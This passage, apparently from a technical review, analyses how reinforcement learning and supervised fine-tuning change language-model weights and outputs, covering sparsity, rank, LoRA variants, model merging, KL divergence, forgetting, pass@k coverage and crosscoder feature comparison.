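However, the test can't distinguish steering from the effect of weight size, because rotation changes the size of individual weights. Rotating the pair 0.030 and 0.001 by 45 degrees gives magnitudes of roughly 0.022 and 0.021, so the pair no longer contains a small weight that changes easily. Shuffling the heads moves small weights to new positions, and a comparison that doesn't undo the shuffle will miss them. The rotation also leaves the singular values of both matrices unchanged, so it disrupts the arrangement of individual entries, which matters for rounding,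 more than the overall geometry that Gate II describes. Comparing weights of equal size before and after the scramble would help tell the explanations apart.

### Agents and preference training

*The Path Not Taken* repeated its measurements on eight models outside mathematics and code reasoning. Six are agents trained by reinforcement learning to search the web, fix software, plan with tools, shop on a simulated website or complete household tasks in a text game. The other two are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with the preference methods DPO and SimPO. The leading subspaces again rotated only slightly, the singular values stayed close to the starting models' values, and the weights that changed tended not to be the principal ones.

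The preference-trained models pose a problem for the theory, although the paper counts them as support. The argument for Gate I assumes that the model learns from answers it has just written, but ordinary DPO and SimPO learn from a fixed set of answer pairs. If the same pattern appears without that condition, small updates may be enough to produce it. All eight models also started from checkpoints that already followed instructions, so these results are weak evidence about training from a base model.

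### Scaling, shared rotation and a simpler account

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, give a different description of what later training does. They studied instruction tuning and distillation on long chains of thought, both forms of SFT, and found two regularities. Training multiplied nearly all the main singular values by a common factor $\alpha$, and it rotated the input and output directions of each matrix in almost the same way:

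$$W_{\text{new}} \approx \alpha\, U Q\, \Sigma\, Q^\top V^\top$$

where $Q$ is the shared rotation. One type of matrix broke the pattern: the attention output matrices of the distilled reasoning models had noticeably higher scaling factors than the rest.

He and Cao's main example of a reasoning model is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B compared with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the same pair on which Zhu and colleagues measured very high $\kappa$ values for SFT. The findings are consistent because multiplying a whole matrix by 0.99 changes every singular value without rotating anything, so even slight uniform scaling can push $\kappa$ far above 1. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each update, might contribute, and it would have a larger effect at the higher learning rates of SFT. He and Cao instead connect the scaling to temperature, or how sharply the model concentrates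 its probability on a few tokens.

Some of the shared rotation may come from the close spacing of singular values in large matrices. Zhu and colleagues point out that when two singular values are equal, turning their input and output directions together by the same angle leaves the matrix unchanged. When the values are merely close, a large shared rotation needs only a tiny change in the weights. He and Cao didn't study reinforcement learning, so we can't assume their formula describes R1-Zero.

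*GRRR* (2026) compares the rotations produced by SFT and reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, its rotations were nearly orthogonal to those of SFT, and the SFT changes were much larger. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning mainly reverses SFT's rotations, since reversing them would mean moving in the opposite direction. When the two methods started separately from the same base model, their rotations were substantially more alike, which is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT and reinforcement learning change separate parts of the matrix.

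A simpler explanation for much of the evidence may be that the weights move very little. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning stays in a "lazy regime", where the weight changes are so small that the model's outputs change almost in proportion to them. The paper predicted each trained model's outputs from a linear approximation around its starting weights. The predictions were very close for models trained by reinforcement learning but broke down for SFT models. Changes this small, wherever they fell in a matrix, would leave its leading directions and singular values nearly intact.

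## Training, trimming or merging the weight change

Researchers have to intervene to find out which weight changes the reasoning model needs, because mapping the changes doesn't establish this. They can, for example, train only some of the weights or remove part of the weight difference.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model in the usual way and recorded which weights differed at the end. They then returned to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data, settings and number of updates, but let only those weights change. At each step they multiplied the gradient of weight $i$ by a mask:

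$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if weight } i \text{ changed in the full run}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They did this once with PRIME and once with the preference method DPO. The restricted PRIME run scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run. The gap is 12 problems and each score has a standard error of about two points, so the result is best treated as a tie. The restricted DPO run averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3% for the full run, so freezing the other weights did not visibly lower scores with either method.

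The paper also claims that the restricted run produces nearly the same model as the full run, because 90.5% of the weights matched in PRIME and 94.0% in DPO. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 80% of the weights ended the full PRIME run unchanged and the restricted run froze those weights, so they had to match. An untrained copy of the starting model would also match on about 80%. Of the 20% that the restricted run could change, only a little over half matched.

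The match rises to 100% with a tolerance of 0.0001 instead of 0.00001. But at the learning rate in these runs, 0.0000005, a weight needs 200 full-sized updates in one direction to move 0.0001, so the starting model might do almost as well on this test.

The mask comes from a finished run, so using it doesn't remove the need for that run, and it carries information about what the run learned. Rounding also makes the result less surprising. The frozen weights had the same stored values before and after full training, so freezing them mostly removes changes too small to affect the bf16 model. A second restricted run with a random mask of the same size would help show how much the choice of weights matters.

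### Choosing the weights in advance

*The Path Not Taken* includes that control. Its masks depend only on the starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the researchers could choose them before any reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights allowed to change | Share of linear-layer weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
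| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Small | 58.6% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Small or non-principal | 74.0% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score at both lengths and moved the model's outputs away from the starting model's most slowly. The "small or non-principal" mask followed full training most closely.

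The differences are modest, though. The random mask scored within 1.5 points of the designed mask of the same size, and the table gives one score per mask, without repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. A model can evidently learn much the same thing by changing quite different sets of weights.

Weight size could again explain the poor result for principal weights. These runs used a learning rate of 0.000001, at which a single update rarely changes the stored value of any weight larger than about 0.00026 in magnitude. Principal weights tend to be large, so training only them would change the bf16 model slowly even if their gradients were just as useful as those of other weights. Repeating the principal-only run at a higher learning rate would help show whether the cause is weight size or less useful gradients.

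### Full rank, with most of the change in a few directions

The nearly full-rank weight differences that Mukherjee and colleagues found can still have most of their size in a few directions. Suppose training pushes four weights by these amounts, in units of 0.00001:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the matrix on the left, the second row is half the first, so the rank is 1. If rounding removes the smallest change, the two files differ by the matrix on the right, which has rank 2, the maximum. Its singular values are about 4.83 and 0.83, so one direction still accounts for 97% of the squared size. The stored change is therefore sparse and full rank, but also close to rank 1.

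Robot-control models show a similar pattern. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes high-rank noise in some checkpoints to low-precision training, which is consistent with the earlier finding in *GeoRA* that a few large singular values dominate the weight changes made by reinforcement learning.

Chan Kha Vu, writing on the blog hav4ik, tested whether the small singular values matter in DeepScaleR. He subtracted the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, its starting model, and decomposed the difference for each attention and feed-forward matrix. The largest singular values were around 0.12, compared with up to 5 for the SFT that had produced the distilled model, and they fell off much faster. He then kept only the top 16, 64 or 256 directions and added the trimmed change back to the distilled model. The scores are for AIME 2024, taking the most common of 8 or 32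 answers to each problem:

| Model | Most common of 8 | Most common of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 52.7% | 59.0% |
| Trimmed to rank 16 | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| Trimmed to rank 64 | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| Trimmed to rank 256 | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Rank 64, with DeepScaleR's embeddings, output head and normalisation layers | 58.8% | 61.3% |

With eight answers per problem, keeping 16 directions preserves the whole gain. With 32 answers, the trimmed models keep a little under half of the gain, but the full gain is only 4.3 points, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The model in the last row scores higher than DeepScaleR itself. Vu calls rank 64 the sweet spot, but ranks 16 and 256 with the same layers copied across reached only 55.0% and 58.8% with 32 answers, so luck on 30 problems is a likelier reason for the higher score. He also points out that GRPO's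 KL penalty may encourage low-rank changes, and that 1,750 updates may be too few for the other directions to matter.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and keeps just one direction per matrix. According to a follow-up, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the resulting model reasons about as well as the fully trained one, and restoring more directions changes little. Both papers enlarge the remaining direction until it is as big as the original change:

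$$\Delta\hat W^{(1)} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sigma_1}\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

If the top direction accounts for 10% of the squared size, this multiplies that direction by about 3.2. So the experiment shows that one amplified direction is enough, but not that the rest of the change was useless.

The top direction seems to settle early. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that its share of the total rises early in training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) uses this regularity to save computation by fitting a straight line to the weights' early movement along one direction and extrapolating it to predict later weights.

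*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* tests both keeping only the top directions of the weight change and removing them, in part of a robot-control model, π0.5. The top four directions kept nearly all the improvement, and removing them left the model worse than before training on five of six benchmarks. The results for a second model, GR00T, were less clear-cut. In one test, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 62.4% to 81.6%. The top four directions alone gave 81.2%, and the rest gave 65.2%. In another test, the rate rose from 75.6% to 84.8%, and the model still reached 81.2% without the top four directions.

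### Training very few numbers

Another way to test rank is to limit it from the start. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the change:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ sets the scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank 1 means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab report in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that LoRA matches full training in reinforcement learning even at ranks as low as 1. They expected this because a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information per answer, whereas SFT supplies a target for every token. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers, so its correctness scores held less than a megabyte of information, even though training changed some 94 billion stored weights. According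 to Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the lab's results, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA uses about 67% as much compute as full training.

LoRA doesn't always match full training exactly. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports 42.5% accuracy for standard LoRA and 44.9% for full training. Even equal scores wouldn't show that the two methods reach the same solution. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different singular structures, though their study isn't specific to reinforcement learning. LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change can be enough, but finding out what full training does requires analysing its weight differences, as Vu did.

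Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the limit much lower. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the change from the base matrix's own leading singular values and directions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

The matrices $P_i$ are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. With 13 of these numbers, a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion weights reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

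GSM8K is an easy test for these models. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, scored 86% on it before any reinforcement learning. On harder sets such as AIME, Morris and colleagues make the less extreme claim that training a thousandth as many parameters gives 90% of the improvement.

Training 13 numbers can also change far more than 13 weights. Each $v_i$ can shift nearly every entry of a matrix by a small amount, so a TinyLoRA update could have almost no sparsity before rounding. The number of changed weights can therefore be in the billions even when training makes only a few independent adjustments.

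*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* seems to contradict this, since it finds that methods with very few trained parameters fail. But those methods, such as VeRA and IA³, learn only scaling vectors, whereas TinyLoRA's parameters control different kinds of change. TinyLoRA's most extreme result is also on an easier task. The form of the update probably matters as much as the number of parameters.

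Researchers also disagree about whether it helps to train along a weight matrix's principal directions. PiSSA, a version of LoRA, does this by starting $A$ and $B$ from the base matrix's leading singular directions and training those. *The Path Not Taken* predicts that PiSSA will work poorly for reinforcement learning. Its experiments compared PiSSA with ordinary LoRA on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B at ranks 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear gain and often collapsed at the higher learning rates, and a test on a Llama model gave similar results. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* reports an even worse collapse, to 0.2% accuracy.

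But that study also tested MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest singular directions. If reinforcement learning tends to avoid principal directions, MiLoRA should do well, but it reached only 18.0%, far below ordinary LoRA. TinyLoRA also fits the theory poorly, because it changes only leading directions and still works. A simpler explanation for PiSSA's collapse is step size. Ordinary LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, so its first updates barely change the product $BA$. PiSSA starts with large values in both matrices, so the same learning rate changes the product much more.

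### Averaging two trained models

If reinforcement learning made its changes in one shared subnetwork, separately trained models might be easy to combine. The simplest method averages the weights of two models with the same base, which is the same as adding half of each weight difference to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tfrac12(\delta_A + \delta_B)$$

Wu and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy for pairs of reinforcement learning models. For SFT models it usually raised it. All the models here came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

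| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before further training | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| Two reinforcement learning models, mean of their scores | 89.1% | 76.3% |
| The same two, with their weights averaged | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| Two SFT models, mean of their scores | 86.5% | 58.5% |
| The same two, with their weights averaged | 94.2% | 71.9% |

The SFT improvement on MATH is partly due to comparing the merged model with the mean of the two original models. One of them scored only 45.5%, which pulls down the mean, and the merged model is barely better than the other one at 71.5%. Averaging a smaller SFT pair raised GSM8K by 1.8 points but lowered MATH by 3.7. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find SFT and reinforcement learning models for a controlled comparison.

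*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) concludes the opposite, that models trained by reinforcement learning are more suitable for merging than SFT models, whatever the merging method, algorithm or base model. It argues that reinforcement learning reduces conflicts between tasks, partly because the model trains on its own answers. Because the two studies disagree, Wu and colleagues' "sparsity curse" can't yet be considered a general property of reinforcement learning.

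They attribute the loss to the nearly orthogonal weight differences they found between separate runs. This is puzzling, because orthogonal changes don't cancel. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several merging methods that deliberately make weight changes more orthogonal to reduce interference. Averaging does halve any change that only one model made, which is why *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) treats those changes separately. But if outputs respond almost linearly to such small changes, halving each model's change should leave roughly half of each improvement, not push the merged model 8 points below the base on MATH.

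Answer formatting might account for some of the drop. In the same study, DeepCoder scores 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the much easier GSM8K. A model that can solve competition problems can also do school arithmetic, so the scoring program probably failed to find many of its answers. A merged model that mixes two answer formats could lose points in the same way.

Conflicting changes seem to do some damage. Wu and colleagues' method, SAR-Merging, finds weights that the two runs moved in opposite directions and keeps the change from whichever model's outputs are more sensitive to that weight. It brought the 7B pair back to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH. Without the sensitivity rule, MATH fell to 63.5%. Even with the full method, the merged model scored slightly below the base on MATH, so it kept none of the gain there.

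### Same weights, unrelated directions

Separate runs can change many of the same weights, as described earlier, and still produce orthogonal changes if they move those weights in unrelated directions. In Wu and colleagues' 7B pair, one run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other 23.3%. By chance, they would share about 3.3% of all weights, but they shared 11.5%, about four-fifths of the weights changed in the first run. The two runs moved 5.6% of all weights in opposite directions, which is nearly half of the shared ones and about what random directions would produce.

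If every change were the same size, we could estimate the cosine similarity of the two weight differences from these shares:

$$\cos(\delta_A,\delta_B) \approx \frac{0.059 - 0.056}{\sqrt{0.143 \times 0.233}} \approx 0.02$$

The numerator is the share of weights that moved in the same direction minus the share that moved in opposite directions. The result is close to zero even though the positions overlap far more than chance predicts. Weight size could explain the overlap, but it wouldn't make the directions agree.

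Not every pair looks like this. Training changed 22.6% of DeepScaleR's weights and 29.7% of DeepCoder's. Of all the weights, 18.5% changed in both models, but only 1.9% moved in opposite directions. The same estimate gives a cosine of about 0.56 between the two changes, even though one model trained on mathematics and the other on code. Averaging the models still cut accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, to 15.2%, from 32.9% and 36.6% in the originals. This is another reason to doubt that orthogonality makes merging fail.

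These results make it hard to defend the idea of a single fixed "reasoning subnetwork". Two runs can improve the same skill by changing the same weights in unrelated ways, so a list of which weights changed leaves out most of what each run learned. Training also works with a random three-quarters of the weights, with 13 shared numbers, or with the very sparse changes that SGD makes. The changed weights in one finished model are therefore one of many solutions, so explaining what they do in DeepScaleR wouldn't explain another model trained from the same base.

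A weaker version of the idea, that some positions are better to train than others, could still be right. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that developers might find part of a subnetwork with a method that needs little compute, such as DPO, and reuse it in a run that needs more. To test this, researchers could use the mask from one run to train a new model on different data, then compare the result with training under a random mask with the same number of weights and the same mix of weight sizes.

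## How far the model's outputs move from the base

Two models with quite different weights can compute the same thing, as the original and scrambled versions of Qwen3-4B-Base did, and small weight changes can sometimes shift a model's outputs a lot. Testing whether a reasoning model still behaves like its base therefore requires comparing the probabilities the two models give to the same text.

### KL divergence in a small case

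KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for the next token $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's,

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose someone asks a model for an odd number, and only three tokens have any real chance:

| Next token | Starting model | Trained model A | Trained model B |
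|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 (right) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 5 (right) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

For model A the sum is

$$0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.10} + 0.40\ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.72} + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.18} \approx 0.805 - 0.235 - 0.059 = 0.511$$

Model B's forward KL is 1.151. Both trained models are right nine times in ten, but B has moved more than twice as far from the starting model as A. KL depends on the order of the two models being compared, and swapping them gives the reverse KL, which is 0.368 for A and 1.364 for B.

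### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Model A cuts the probability of 2 and keeps 3 and 5 in their original proportion of four to one. Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions like this because the model learns from its own samples. The starting model writes 3 four times as often as 5, so the correct answers it learns from have about the same ratio.

SFT trains the model to match the examples, so if every example gives the answer 5, training pushes the model towards B. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, points out that SFT raises the probability of the example actions however unlikely the starting model was to produce them.

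Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a version of this argument in *RL's Razor*. If a model discards its wrong answers, the distribution of its remaining answers is closer to the original, measured by reverse KL, than any other distribution that is always right. Repeatedly fitting the model to its own filtered answers then leads to the closest model that is always right. The proof assumes a right-or-wrong reward and a mathematically convenient family of models, and they acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form such a family.

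Small gradient steps can also depart from this ideal. In a model with one adjustable score per token, training reinforces 3 more often than 5 because the model produces 3 more often, so its lead grows beyond four to one. The model stays near its base but gradually stops producing the rarer correct answer.

### Forgetting after reinforcement learning and SFT

Training a model on a new task can damage its unrelated abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They compared SFT with reinforcement learning that used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

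The team tried many training settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, whereas SFT weakened older abilities as it improved the new one, most sharply in mathematics. For the language models, learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.00005 in reinforcement learning and from 0.00001 to 0.00009 in SFT. This overlap makes it harder to attribute the gap to larger steps in SFT, which is a serious concern when comparing released checkpoints. However, the mathematics solutions used for SFT came from DeepSeek-R1, whose long answers are probably very different from those of a small instruction-tuned model. SFT on text closer to the model's own might have done less damage.

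Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They chose the forward KL between the starting and trained models on prompts from the new task. In the language models, a quadratic function of this KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$).

They compared other predictors in a small image network. Pretraining taught it to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, with any even digit accepted as a label for an even one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing:

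| What changed | $R^2$ for forgetting |
|---|---|
| Outputs, forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs, reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted distance or spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, two distance measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weights, total absolute change | 0.34 |

Some networks did not forget after large changes to their weights, while others forgot after small changes. The distance between two models' weights is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their outputs.

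The correlation with KL could still have come from some other property of reinforcement learning, so the team also tested SFT with different training labels. For each image, they calculated which distribution over correct labels was closest to the pretrained network's own probabilities, and drew the label from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. So SFT can preserve old abilities if its target is close enough to the starting model.

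A comparison on the chemistry task showed that penalising wrong answers wasn't the important difference either. A method that only reinforced the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which trains on fixed answer pairs, behaved like SFT.

### Does KL predict forgetting elsewhere?

Later results support the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning more clearly than the claim that KL always predicts forgetting. *GFT* (2026) found that SFT moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B furthest from its base in KL, while GRPO kept it close. SFT also lowered scores on two sets of arithmetic word problems and a science and mathematics test, but GRPO largely preserved them. In *Simple Recipe Works*, robot models forgot earlier tasks when SFT replaced reinforcement learning. Removing other parts of the recipe also caused forgetting, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough to prevent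 it.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the prediction that higher KL goes with more forgetting on two datasets. The correlation was moderately positive on one dataset, but on the other, KL often correlated negatively with forgetting of instruction-following. Each correlation used only six results, so they give reason to doubt the prediction but don't refute it.

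*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL divergence correlated with forgetting when training used evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights. It found no such correlation in GRPO with a KL penalty, where old-task accuracy stayed stable across a range of KL values. The same KL can therefore come with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method.

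This may be because these studies usually measure KL on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from KL measured on the old task. It argues that a penalty on the new task's KL protects old abilities only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. For example, a model trained on mathematics could keep almost the same probabilities on mathematics while its probabilities on poetry change a lot.

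### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even a model that stays close to its base could have learned to solve problems that the base can't. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem.

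Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They tracked Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
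| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps, which lowered pass@256 by less than a point on Omni-MATH and raised it on MATH500. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, which was most of the total loss.

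The base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses could inflate these counts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. They found sound reasoning in the base model's solutions to five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and in the trained model's solutions to four of six.

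Staying close to the base didn't guarantee wider coverage. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 was much lower. Distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened coverage, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B beat its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. SFT can move a model towards another model's text, which makes it prone to forgetting but also lets it teach solutions the student would rarely find on its own.

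### Prolonged training and later replies

The developers of ProRL argued that longer training on more varied tasks could extend a model's abilities, especially where the starting model was weak. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this claim, and four of them had also worked on ProRL. They compared ProRL with its starting point, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, giving both models up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks:

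| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had. Chance affects which rare successes appear in a sample, but if the two models had the same coverage, it would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is good evidence of a net loss. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three puzzle tasks the first version kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. Both results partly support the original claim about less familiar tasks.

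ProRL's individual tokens became less predictable on average, but its final answers to the same question became more alike, so more varied wording doesn't necessarily lead to more varied answers.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though a larger number that the base had solved became unsolvable.

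They attribute this to standard training spending most of its updates on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is right, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can also concentrate probability on a few solutions and make others less likely.

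To test this, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight of the model's answers were wrong. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal in this case, but they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which lowers its probability and leaves more probability for other answers. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks.

They then developed a gentler version that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model already solves about half the time. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base and 46.7% for GRPO. Its lead over the base was only three problems, and on the other three benchmarks its pass@256 was at most 0.4 points higher than the base's. Its pass@1 was also slightly below GRPO's. Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce coverage.

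The evidence suggests that current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, while adding a smaller number that the base model could not reach in practice. These may not be strictly new, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Even zero successes in 8,192 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.04%. A model that goes from that rate to 90% has gained something useful, whether or not the ability counts as new.

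### What an average can hide

Researchers usually report KL as an average per token, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens. The KL for a whole text is the sum of the expected KLs at each position:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{text}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}_t\big]$$

where the expectation is over texts written by the starting model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most of its fine-tuning runs on GSM8K had a per-token KL of 0.3 or less. Over 200 tokens, an average of 0.3 adds up to 60, so a low figure per token can still mean a large change in complete answers.

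Much smaller differences can matter too. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake at each token with probability 0.001, and training halves that to 0.0005. The KL is only about 0.0002 per token, but over 2,000 tokens the chance of avoiding every mistake rises from 13.5% to 36.8%.

The change can also be concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose two models give the same probabilities at all but five tokens in a 5,000-token solution. At each of those five, training raises the probability of writing "Wait" and checking the work from 0.1 to 0.6. The KL at each is about 0.55, so the average over the solution is only 0.00055, but the chance of at least one check rises from 41% to 99%.

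The same problem weakens another of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the base model gave low perplexity to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, and concluded that the base model was likely to write such solutions itself. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token. If a base model gives 995 tokens a probability of 0.9 and five decisive ones a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is 1.14, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. But the base model would choose all five decisive tokens only once in ten billion tries.

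## Comparing internal features of base and RL-trained models

Comparing output probabilities shows how far a trained model has moved from its base, but not which internal changes moved it. Researchers look for those changes by comparing the features in the two models' activations. One way is to train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model, but the two SAEs would learn different dictionaries of features even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only 30% of the features in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B also appeared when training began from a different random seed.

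### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids this problem by using a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability research. Both models read the same text, and an encoder combines the base model's activations $h_0$ and the trained model's activations $h_1$ into one list of feature strengths:

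$$f = \text{ReLU}(E_0 h_0 + E_1 h_1 + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the common list:

$$\hat h_0 = c_0 + \sum_k f_k\, d_{0,k}, \qquad \hat h_1 = c_1 + \sum_k f_k\, d_{1,k}$$

A feature $k$ therefore has one strength $f_k$ on each token but two directions, $d_{0,k}$ in the base model and $d_{1,k}$ in the trained one. If the feature helps to rebuild only the trained model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers test for this with the relative decoder size:

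$$r_k = \frac{\|d_{1,k}\|}{\|d_{0,k}\| + \|d_{1,k}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, a value near 1 that only the trained model has it, and a value near 0 that only the base has it. Here is an invented example with two features and two-dimensional activations:

| Feature | Strength on this token | Direction in base | Direction in trained model | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
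| Arithmetic | 1.5 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 |
| Rechecking a result | 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 1 |

With the offsets $c_0$ and $c_1$ at zero, the crosscoder rebuilds the base model's activations as (3, 0) and the trained model's as (3, 6). If the base direction for rechecking were (0, 1), the relative size would be 0.75, meaning both models have the feature but it is stronger in the trained one.

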